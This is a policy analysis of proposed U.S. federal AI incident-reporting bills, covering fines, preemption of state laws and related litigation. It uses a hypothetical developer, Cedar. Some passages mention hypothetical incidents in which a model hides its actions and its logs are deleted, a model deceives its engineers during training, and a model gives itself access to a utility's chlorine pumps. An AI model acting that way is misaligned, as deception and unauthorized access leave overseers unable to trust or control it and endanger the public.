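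The closest model for the AI Incident Reporting Act is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It directs companies in critical industries to report major cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. Its ban on using reports in court is worded almost the same as the one in Moran's bill. Unlike Moran's bill, it lets the agency share information with prosecutors and regulators if a company didn't report it and the agency had to subpoena it. The 2022 act also requires companies to preserve relevant data. Moran could add both provisions to the bill.

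That act offers little evidence about whether protection makes companies more candid, because the duty depends on a final rule and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing one. The SEC's rule shows what can happen without protection, since it requires public disclosure and investors can sue over what a company writes. In the first months, many companies filed notices of "material" cyberattacks before deciding whether the attacks were material, so an SEC official asked them to use a different heading. Investors often learned little from these notices.

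### Whether the fines would deter concealment

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Cedar is a large developer, so all three states could fine it.

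The FRONTIER Act also has a $1 million maximum, but the U.S. House text counts each day of a continuing violation separately. The AI Incident Reporting Act also counts each day separately, with a $2 million maximum. Suppose Cedar conceals the March incident and officials find out 90 days or a year after the deadline.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine after 90 days | Maximum fine after 365 days |
|---|---|---|
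| California, New York or Illinois (first violation) | $1 million | $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act | $90 million | $365 million |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | $180 million | $730 million |

Cedar earns about $5.5 million a day, so it would earn enough to pay California's fine in less than four and a half hours. SB 1047 would have set penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that used $1 billion of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

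A company that cared only about money would conceal an incident if the benefit, B, were greater than the fine, F, multiplied by the probability, p, of getting caught:

B > p × F

Suppose reporting would cost Cedar $20 million in lost contracts, and Cedar expects a 10 percent chance that the government will discover the concealment after a year. The expected fine is $100,000 in California, $36.5 million under the FRONTIER Act and $73 million under the AI Incident Reporting Act. Both federal bills would deter Cedar, but California's law would not, even if Cedar were certain to be caught, because the $1 million fine is less than the $20 million in lost contracts.

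These are maximum fines, and courts and agencies often impose much less. If Cedar expected to pay a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would fall to $3.65 million under the FRONTIER Act and $7.3 million under the AI Incident Reporting Act, and neither would be enough. The chance of getting caught would then matter more than the size of the fine. New York's financial regulator fined Residential Mortgage Services $1.5 million in 2021 for failing to report a data breach, which the regulator had found during a routine examination. The state AI laws don't provide for routine examinations by the office that receives the reports, although Illinois's yearly audits may uncover unreported incidents. The Secretary's subpoena power under the AI Incident Reporting Act would help only once someone had a reason to use it.

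Employees are the most likely source of that reason. Neither federal bill protects them the way California and Illinois do, so an engineer who told Commerce about Cedar's deleted logs would have to rely on other laws if Cedar fired her. Adding whistleblower protection might be a stronger deterrent than doubling the fine.

Daily fines also discourage late reports. The longer Cedar waits, the more it would owe if it reported, so a company that misses the deadline by a month may decide never to report. The AI Incident Reporting Act partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider good-faith efforts to comply. The FRONTIER Act lists no such factors. A fixed reduction in fines for companies that report before anyone asks would be clearer than either Act's approach.

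The FRONTIER Act requires an attorney general to sue to impose a fine, while the AI Incident Reporting Act lets the Secretary of Commerce assess one after a hearing inside the department. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not fine people for securities fraud without a jury trial, and a developer would probably raise the same objection to a fine from Commerce. The government could reply that a duty to report AI incidents has no close equivalent among the common-law claims for which the Constitution guarantees a jury. Suing in court from the start would avoid this dispute.

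Concealing an incident can bring penalties beyond the reporting law's fines. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. The company paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the breach secret for about a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. The conviction probably worried other executives more than the settlement did, since shareholders bear most of the cost of a corporate fine. None of the five AI texts makes an executive personally liable for hiding an incident.

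## Writing the clause that displaces state law

Cedar would have to report its March incident separately to New York, Illinois, California and the federal government unless Congress displaced some of the state laws. The federal proposals of 2026 range from permanently banning new state reporting rules to keeping stronger ones in place.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and courts recognize three ways federal law can preempt, or displace, state rules. In express preemption, Congress writes a clause that identifies the state rules it is displacing, and judges decide which rules the words cover.

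Conflict preemption applies even if the federal law has no preemption clause. It occurs when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law seriously obstructs Congress's goals. If federal law ordered developers to keep incident reports secret and a state ordered them to publish the same reports, no company could comply with both. But a state deadline of 15 days doesn't conflict with a federal deadline of 72 hours, because a company can meet both.

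Field preemption occurs when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for the states. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state provision on the registration of foreign nationals, even though it punished only what federal law already prohibited. Courts seldom infer field preemption on subjects that states have long regulated, such as public safety.

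Conflict preemption can still apply when a statute has an express preemption clause. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the statute preserved people's right to sue carmakers, but the Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, and the claim would have removed that choice.

### The main options

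Congress has four main choices for state reporting rules.

- A ceiling, such as the federal statute on medical devices, which bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.
- A floor, such as the federal health privacy rules, which leave stricter state privacy laws in force.
- A pause, which suspends state laws for a fixed period. The laws stay on the books, so states can normally enforce them again when the pause ends.
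- Silence, which leaves courts to apply the doctrines of conflict and field preemption.

A temporary ban on state laws can outlast its original term. In 1998 Congress banned most state taxes on internet access for three years, then repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2016. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* describes the three-year bar in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act as narrower than the ten-year moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025.

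The wording of an express clause matters as much as the type. Bullock compares several phrases that Congress has used or might use. "Relating to" is very broad and would displace any state law connected to AI. "Expressly regulates", from the federal law on commercial email, is narrow because it displaces a state law only if that law names the forbidden subject. "Specifically regulating", the phrase in the June draft, falls between the two, and no existing preemption statute uses it. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes the White House's March 2026 recommendations, which would displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Judges would then have to weigh the burden of each state rule, and they would probably uphold a 15-day reporting deadline but might reject a two-hour one.

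Congress doesn't have to replace the state rules it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airline fares while the federal government was giving up its own control of them. A preemption clause can therefore cover more companies than the federal duties in the same act.

### The FRONTIER Act's clause

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act limits state and local AI rules, with no end date. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, no state or local government may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting.

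The bill defines the last of these as a developer's reports to any government body about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". Examples include theft of weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm and failed safeguards. The definition also covers other events in a model's development, training, evaluation or release that bear on the model's potential for catastrophic harm.

The first part of this definition is not limited to catastrophes, so it could cover ordinary accidents. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions to its motor vehicle agency. These companies build AI models, and a collision is a safety incident. If California tightened that rule, a company could argue that section 9 blocked the change, although the sponsors were presumably not thinking about cars.

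The definition covers only reporting "by a developer". California's whistleblower protection should therefore survive. States could also go on accepting reports from the public.

### What the exceptions save

States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers. Every state requires businesses to notify people when hackers steal their personal data, and Cedar would still have to do so. A state attorney general investigating Cedar for fraud could demand its incident records.

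A state might try to use this exception by requiring any company whose software causes a death to report it within three days. Such a law wouldn't mention AI, but if most of the companies it affected were AI developers, a court might decide that it targeted them. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which Bullock uses to interpret the June draft, the Supreme Court held that California couldn't avoid a federal ban on state regulation of slaughterhouses by regulating the sale of their meat instead.

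Another exception lets states regulate how organizations and individuals use AI, as long as they impose no substantive obligations on developers regarding a model's development, training, evaluation or release. A state could require the water utility in the earlier example to report that a model had given itself access to the chlorine pumps, which would fill a gap in the current American texts.

The boundary is unclear when one company both builds and operates a model. The bill counts any entity that builds, trains or owns a model as a developer unless it is "solely a deployer". Suppose a state required everyone who operates a chatbot to report serious injuries. Cedar, which runs its own models for customers, would argue that this imposes a new reporting obligation on a developer. The state would reply that it is regulating deployment, and that an injury months after release is unrelated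 to training, evaluation or release. Both arguments are reasonable. Even a hospital that had trained a small scheduling model could make Cedar's argument.

The exception for minors is broader. States may adopt laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors from harms" that arise from the use of AI, even if those laws impose obligations on developers. This should protect reporting duties too, so Illinois could still pass the requirement in its other bill that large chatbot providers report a minor's death or injury. But it couldn't use this exception to extend the requirement to adults.

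States may also set rules for the AI systems their governments buy or use. California could refuse to buy Cedar's model unless Cedar agreed to report incidents involving it within 24 hours. Extending that condition to every model Cedar makes would be riskier. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law, because the state was using its purchasing power to regulate them. California would be in a stronger position than Wisconsin, which had no express exception to rely on. But the FRONTIER Act's exception mentions only procurement or use "by State governments", so a city that wanted the same contract term would have to argue that it was acting as an ordinary customer.

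### Whether existing laws are "new"

The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "new", and courts could read the word in several ways. California's reporting duty has been in force since January 2026. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, California would argue that its 15-day report was not a new obligation and that the state could keep enforcing it.

The most natural reading of "new" is that states could keep the laws they had already adopted but couldn't add to them. Courts try to give every word in a statute some effect, and this reading gives "new" an obvious one. The drafting history also helps California. The June draft said that states could not "continue in effect" the laws it covered. The July bill omits those words and adds "new", so a judge comparing the two texts could reasonably conclude that the sponsors had decided to spare existing laws.

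The sponsors' explanations suggest that the clause also displaces existing laws. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes it as aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from the office of the other lead sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, gives the purpose as a uniform national standard that prevents a patchwork of state rules. Sparing existing laws would preserve that patchwork, because three states would keep their different deadlines and definitions while the other 47 could not copy any of them. On this reading, any separate state obligation is "new", so the word adds almost nothing.

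"New" could also mean "beyond what federal law requires". California would then argue that reporting to the state within 15 days adds no burden for a developer who has already told Commerce within 72 hours. The developer would answer that reporting to a second agency is an extra obligation. This reading is the least likely, because the bill doesn't use "in addition to", Congress's familiar phrase for the idea.

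A court could uphold California's existing rule or find that the act displaces it. The text favors California, and many judges give little weight to a summary that a member's office wrote and Congress never voted on. But a judge who cared more about the act's purpose would have good evidence that it was meant to replace the three state laws.

Even if "new" refers to time, some cases would be hard to decide. Many duties in the Illinois law begin in 2028, so a court would have to decide whether an obligation dates from when the legislature adopts it or from when companies must first comply. If New York's oversight office issued a regulation in 2028 requiring a full analysis of each incident's cause, the obligation would be new even though the statute behind it was old.

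It is also unclear whether "substantive" covers deadlines. Suppose that, after the federal act passed, California cut its reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The state might argue that this change is procedural, since developers already had to report. But a court would probably block the amendment, because a shorter deadline changes how fast a company must investigate, and timing is a large part of the substance of a reporting clause. California could provide in the same amendment that the 15-day deadline would return if a court blocked the shorter one.

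Congress could settle in one sentence whether Section 9 displaces existing state laws. The 1998 ban on internet access taxes spared taxes that states already imposed and enforced before October 1 of that year. Section 9 could similarly spare laws enacted before a stated date. If the sponsors want to displace those laws, they could delete "new" and restore "continue in effect". According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and either could propose such a change.

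### Preemption where there is no federal duty

The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty covers only frontier models, but its preemption clause, section 9, applies to "an AI model" and to every company that builds, trains or owns one. Suppose California passed a law in 2028 that required incident reports for models above 10^25 operations. Read literally, section 9 would block that law. The developer of the 9.6 × 10^25 model in the earlier example would then have no duty to report to either government.

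California could argue for a narrower reading. It could point to the relevant paragraph's heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", and to the summary from Trahan's office, which describes preemption as matched to the functions the act performs. It could also invoke the presumption that Congress doesn't displace state safety laws without saying so clearly. But the Supreme Court held in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) that this presumption doesn't apply when Congress has written an express preemption clause.

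The developer's arguments are stronger, so the state law would probably fail. The bill defines "frontier model" and "frontier developer" and uses both terms throughout, so courts would assume that the drafters chose different words in section 9 for a reason. Section 9 also has its own definition of an AI developer, with no compute threshold. A judge can use a heading to interpret unclear text, but not to override clear text.

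The gap could grow because the Under Secretary can raise the federal compute threshold, which would narrow the reporting duty but not the preemption. If the threshold rose to 10^27, the federal reporting duty would no longer cover a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, and no state could pass a new law to cover it.

Limiting section 9 to frontier models and frontier developers would close the gap below the present threshold. A better clause would displace a state reporting rule only when the federal act requires the same developer to report on the same model. Preemption would then narrow automatically whenever the federal reporting duty narrowed.

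State rules could also disappear without a replacement if a court struck down the federal duties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a 2026 post from the Canary Institute, warns that nothing in the bill makes preemption depend on those duties. A company might argue, for example, that the requirement to publish a safety framework violates its freedom of speech. Courts usually remove an invalid provision and leave the rest of the statute in force, so a successful challenge could end the federal requirement but not the ban on state requirements.

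The danger is smaller for incident reporting than for published frameworks, because governments have long required companies to file confidential safety reports. Congress could still remove it by making each part of the ban last only as long as the matching federal duty.

### The June draft's three-year bar

The June discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have barred states from establishing, continuing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

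This clause clearly covered existing laws that regulated development. The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. It preserved state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, along with general laws and remedies under the common law, which is the law judges have developed through their decisions.

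Under these definitions, the clause would probably have blocked part of California's reporting rule and left the rest in force. California could still have required a report if thieves stole a model's weights a year after its release and someone died as a result. But the clause would probably have blocked the requirement to report that a model had deceived its engineers during training. California could have argued that requiring a report doesn't control how anyone trains a model. But Bullock expects courts to look at how a law works in practice, and a duty to disclose problems in training is at least partly a regulation of training.

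Cedar's March incident is harder to classify because Cedar's employees were already using the model. Elsewhere in the draft, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but the preemption section had its own definition, which required only that the model be available for use. California could therefore have argued that Cedar deployed the model when it let its own engineers use it.

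Commentators disagreed about which laws the draft would displace. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) included the view that the California and Illinois safety laws would survive, while FPF thought those laws were most at risk. Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp wrote that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on identifying AI-generated content.

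Bullock thought the draft would go much further and displace parts of a Texas law that prohibits developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He was less sure about laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. They are written as rules for companies that operate chatbots, but a company might have to change how it trains its model to comply.

The July clause would leave nearly all of these laws in place, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* correctly calls it narrower than the June version. For incident reporting, however, it is broader, because it covers incidents after release, which the June draft left to the states, and it never expires.

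### A bill without a general clause

The AI Incident Reporting Act has no general preemption clause, so state reporting laws would survive unless a court found that they conflicted with the Act or that Congress meant to occupy the whole field. A court is unlikely to find that intent in so narrow a bill, and the deadlines don't conflict, because Cedar could meet both. SB 53 also allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule. Developers would then not have to report twice, even without preemption.

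The U.S. House text would expressly displace only state laws that interfere with its protections for reports, including the ban on using reported information to regulate or penalize the developer.

Few states would hold a federal report, because the bill lets the Secretary share reports only with other "agencies", which it defines as federal bodies. But a developer may send the same facts to both governments. Suppose Cedar reports to Commerce on March 8, on time, and to California on March 20, four days late. If California tries to fine it, Cedar could argue that the state is using information Cedar had already submitted to Commerce.

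California would reply that it learned the facts from Cedar's state report. The bill's exception for independently obtained information might not help California, because it covers only liability for the "underlying incident, conduct, or capability" in the federal report. A late filing with a state agency isn't clearly any of these. California should still win, because otherwise a developer could escape state penalties by telling Commerce first. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting the report Commerce receives instead of the information in it.

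### Proposals that keep stronger state rules

Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would set minimum requirements that states could exceed, as would the SAFE AI Act, proposed by Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy. Under either bill, California could shorten its reporting deadline or cover smaller models without waiting for Congress.

Deciding which rule is stronger can be difficult. Suppose federal law required a brief report within 72 hours, and a state required a full analysis of the cause within 30 days. The state's deadline is weaker, but its report is more demanding. If a federal floor displaced every state rule that was weaker in some respect, a developer could challenge the 30-day rule and California's current 15-day deadline. Congress can avoid this comparison by displacing a state rule only when a developer can't comply with both that rule and the federal one. In this example, a developer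 can send a short report on the third day and a long one on the thirtieth, so both requirements would remain in force.

### Five state rules under each clause

Suppose Congress passed one of these proposals in March 2027, and developers then challenged five state rules in court:

- California's existing duty to report within 15 days
- a 2028 amendment that cuts the deadline to 48 hours
- a 2028 law that requires incident reports for models trained with more than 10^25 operations
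- a law that requires chatbots to refuse to give minors instructions for suicide
- the negligence suit by the family of the hospital patient who died after Cedar left its model running

In the table, "either way" means that both sides would have a good argument. The results for the June draft would last three years.

| State rule | FRONTIER Act (July) | June draft | AI Incident Reporting Act | November proposals |
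|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-day report | Either way | Probably displaced before release, survives after | Survives | Survives |
| 48-hour deadline | Probably displaced | Probably displaced before release, survives after | Survives | Survives |
| Reports on smaller models | Probably displaced | Probably displaced before release, survives after | Survives | Survives |
| Chatbot rule for minors | Survives | Either way | Survives | Survives |
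| Negligence suit | Survives | Survives | Survives, but the family can't use the federal report | Survives |

Under the June draft, whether the chatbot rule survived would depend on how companies could comply with it. If a filter on the finished product could block the instructions, the state could defend the rule as regulating a deployed service. If only retraining worked, the developer would have a good argument that the rule regulated development. The July bill's exception for minors avoids this dispute.

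The negligence suit is less secure under the July bill than it appears in the table. Section 9 covers any state "requirement", and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that this word can include the duties that judges enforce in negligence cases. The family would then have to rely on the exception for general laws, which should apply because negligence law covers everyone from drivers to drugmakers. The June draft offered more certainty because it expressly preserved common-law remedies.

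The effect of section 9 would depend on what the family accused Cedar of doing. If the family argued that Cedar was careless to keep running a model it knew was hiding its actions, the suit would have little to do with reporting. If the family argued that Cedar should have warned the state about the deleted logs, Cedar would reply that a verdict against it would create a new duty to report incidents, which section 9 forbids. A careful lawyer for the family would therefore rely on the first argument.

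## Should states keep their own reporting rules?

However well a preemption clause is drafted, Congress would have to decide whether to remove the state reporting laws at all. The arguments for a single national rule each have some merit, but together they mostly support creating a good federal reporting duty, which could exist alongside state duties. Supporters argue that developers sell the same model in every state, that duplicate reports waste effort in a crisis, that states lack classified information and technical staff, and that the largest states would otherwise set policy for everyone.

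### The arguments for one national rule

Developers train the same model for customers in every state. If Cedar's model hides its actions from engineers in California, it may do the same to customers anywhere, so every state has much the same interest in the incident. This supports a single national standard, which the FRONTIER Act's sponsors called for in the July press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", and Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on".

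Separate state rules cause the most trouble when they require different versions of a product, but a reporting duty doesn't require Cedar to change its model. Businesses already follow separate state laws on notifying people whose personal data is stolen. California passed the first in 2002, Alabama passed the last in 2018, and companies with customers nationwide comply with all of them. Those companies complain about the cost, but Congress has never agreed on a replacement, so separate state rules can last a long time.

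The argument about expertise is stronger. Bullock writes that the federal government has vastly more regulatory capacity than any state and is the only body that can realistically run complex national security projects. If thieves copied Cedar's weights, intelligence agencies might recognize their methods from earlier attacks, while California's emergency office would know only what Cedar told it. This is a reason for Commerce to receive a report, but it would receive the same report whether or not California got one too. Federal officials can also be unprepared. Bullock observed that when the administration restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the government had apparently been caught by surprise and had to improvise. A state that receives its own reports can still act if the federal office neglects the ones it gets.

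California, New York and Illinois have about a fifth of the country's people, yet their laws bind companies whose models are used nationwide. KPMG and Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* both expect such early laws to become a de facto standard. Texans can't vote out a California legislator who writes a bad rule, which is a serious objection to state laws that change a model's answers. But a Texan gets the same answers whether or not Cedar has filed a report with California. The Supreme Court has also allowed state laws with larger effects outside the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the affected farms were in other states.

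The states also acted when Congress did not, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as a state-led approach. If California had waited for Congress, no American law would now require a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident.

### What three reports would cost

The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) quotes President Trump's complaint that 50 different state regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". The frontier laws apply to few start-ups, since a training run above the compute threshold costs about $70 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate.

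Much of the work is the same in every state for a covered company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the Illinois law closely follows the other two. Cedar could therefore design one procedure for all three states around the strictest deadline, 72 hours from a reasonable belief. The main differences are the filing systems, Illinois's second recipient, and how certain Cedar must be before it must report.

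Cedar's engineers would need to establish what happened even without a reporting law, so the table gives rough guesses only for the legal work that remains after that.

| Task | First state | Another state with a similar law | Another state with its own definition and form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the incident qualifies | 10 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Write the statement | 4 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours |
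| File it | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | 15 hours | 4 hours | 15 hours |

Reporting to all three states instead of only California would add nine hours of work, including one for the second Illinois filing. At $1,000 an hour, that would cost $9,000, which Cedar earns in less than three minutes. The extra work would be about 200 hours if all 50 states copied California, and about 735 hours if each state wrote its own definition and form. In the second case, ten lawyers would have to work around the clock to finish within 72 hours.

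The burden therefore depends more on how similar the laws are than on how many there are. The three current laws are similar, but they may diverge. California is considering stricter standards after the hack of Hugging Face, and another state might respond to a different accident with a different definition.

Reporting to several states also causes worse problems than legal fees. The engineers who understand Cedar's logs are also needed to contain the model, and if four agencies each want a two-hour call before March 4, the lead engineer loses a full working day. Cedar's statements on March 16 may also differ from those on March 4 because it has learned more. A plaintiff could present an honest correction as a contradiction, so Cedar's lawyers would want to update New York and Illinois whenever they told California something new.

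Removing the state laws wouldn't guarantee that developers had to file only one report per incident. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. If someone stole Cedar's weights, several federal agencies might want a report. Congress could reduce that duplication without changing state laws.

### The risk of a weak national rule

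States can usually correct a law faster than Congress can. Governor Hochul signed New York's amended act about three months after the original, before any developer had to comply with either. After a hack that injured nobody, California's legislature could remove the injury requirement from its definition of an incident in one session. If federal law set a ceiling on state rules, only Congress could make such a change.

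Congress may take decades to update a law. It passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, and by the early 1990s a court had exposed the act's limits by striking down most of a federal ban on asbestos. Congress didn't substantially revise the act until 2016. Bullock worries that an AI framework that is good for 2026 will similarly stay in place while the models become much more dangerous. He regards the three state laws as foundations for later ones and expects states to pass rules in the next few years that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026.

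States can change their laws quickly, but the new law isn't always stronger. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act while two challenges to it were pending. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, objected that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). A federal floor would prevent a state under pressure from weakening its rules below a set minimum, which state laws alone can't do.

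State laws also affect the bargaining in Congress. Chemical companies supported the 2016 revision partly because states had begun to write their own rules and the companies wanted uniform ones. AI developers may likewise accept a demanding federal law in exchange for relief from state rules. Congress would have less to offer them if it had already banned state rules or promised never to displace any. The chance to make this trade is probably the best argument for some preemption, but the argument depends on Congress getting a strong reporting duty in return.

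### From the 2025 moratorium to the defense bill

The House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by a single vote in May 2025. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general asked Congress to reject it, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, later did the same. Republican Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version, but Blackburn abandoned it. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on July 1.

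AI companies were divided. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from state rules. In August, it suggested that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, it said that a federal law would be preferable but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one.

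In November, President Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Thirty-six attorneys general objected, and the leaders dropped the idea in early December (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). The same article reported that Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to spend millions of dollars against the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act.

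### The executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, including any that unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose or report information, and made states with onerous laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. White House adviser David Sacks had defended the measure as a tool against "the most onerous and excessive state regulation", according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

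Governor Newsom became the most visible opponent of this policy, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, argued that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation. Alan Butler, the president of EPIC, wrote in December that the U.S. president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

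DeSantis and Butler are right about the law. The Constitution places itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law. An executive order mainly tells federal officials how to use powers they already have. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican nationals after an international court ruled in their favor. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the president's memorandum could not displace the state's rules by itself.

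The task force therefore has to persuade a judge. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a process in which Commerce identifies a state law and refers it to the Justice Department, which must then sue and win an injunction. Cedar would have to keep reporting to California until the court ruled. Even so, Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) warns that the order could discourage states from passing new laws. The threat to broadband money also puts pressure on states without overriding their laws, since a state can keep its law if it is willing to lose the money.

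A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation only if Congress has given it that power. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. The commission's statutes cover communications by wire and radio, so it would struggle to show that they apply to a developer's report about deleted logs. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement that treats laws like Colorado's original act as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains an agency's view and doesn't bind a court, so this one could not end a state's reporting duty.

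### How the lawsuits have gone

No company or federal agency appears to have sued over the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. Three other suits, all filed by Elon Musk's company xAI, give some indication of how courts might respond to such a challenge.

In April 2026, xAI challenged Colorado's original law, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The executive order named only one state AI law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). A magistrate judge suspended enforcement at both sides' request, according to HR Dive (2026), and Colorado replaced the law before any court decided whether it was constitutional.

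The California case is more relevant to reporting because it concerns a law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. California told the appeals court that public transparency was an important government interest. Incident reporting rules should be easier to defend, since the reports go confidentially to an agency and consist mostly of facts. If the appeals court upheld the disclosure law, a free-speech challenge to California's incident reports would look weak. If it struck the law down, the state could still argue that incident reports differ in these two ways.

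In September, a federal court in Minnesota refused xAI's request to block the state's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and did not discuss whether the company was likely to win. xAI has appealed. The ruling has little bearing on frontier laws, except that delay could also count against a developer that wants to stop the New York or Illinois act before January 1, 2027, since it has already waited a long time.

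The task force would have a difficult case against any of the three reporting rules. After the pork decision, it couldn't win just by showing that a law affects companies in other states. It also couldn't argue that the rules conflict with a federal duty to report frontier AI incidents, because Congress hasn't created one.

### Congress after the June draft

In March, the White House recommended a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the recommendations "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The June draft of the Great American AI Act offered more regulation in return for preemption, and critics objected to both. According to Bullock, House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock disagreed, but thought the draft would do more harm than good unless its preemption became narrower. The consumer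 group Public Knowledge also opposed the draft because of its preemption clause.

Several critics changed their minds after the sponsors rewrote the clause in July. Public Knowledge endorsed the FRONTIER Act because the new text left states their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. The safety group Encode called the bill "meaningfully better", and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised its "coherent federal standard". These statements come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, a collection chosen by her staff that leaves out groups that still objected. They still show that some consumer and safety groups would accept narrow preemption in exchange for a substantial federal law.

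The Senate's September draft would have gone further in both regulation and preemption. According to Stan, the negotiators were Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz, and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published any text at the time.

The November elections changed the bargaining again. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. They expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible. In July, Trahan promised developers a single standard, but her November revision of the FRONTIER Act would protect stronger state rules. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats can refuse to pass the kind of preemption he wants. Unless one side gives way, the state laws will stay, and from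 January 1 developers will have to comply with New York's and Illinois's reporting rules as well as California's.

### Possible compromises

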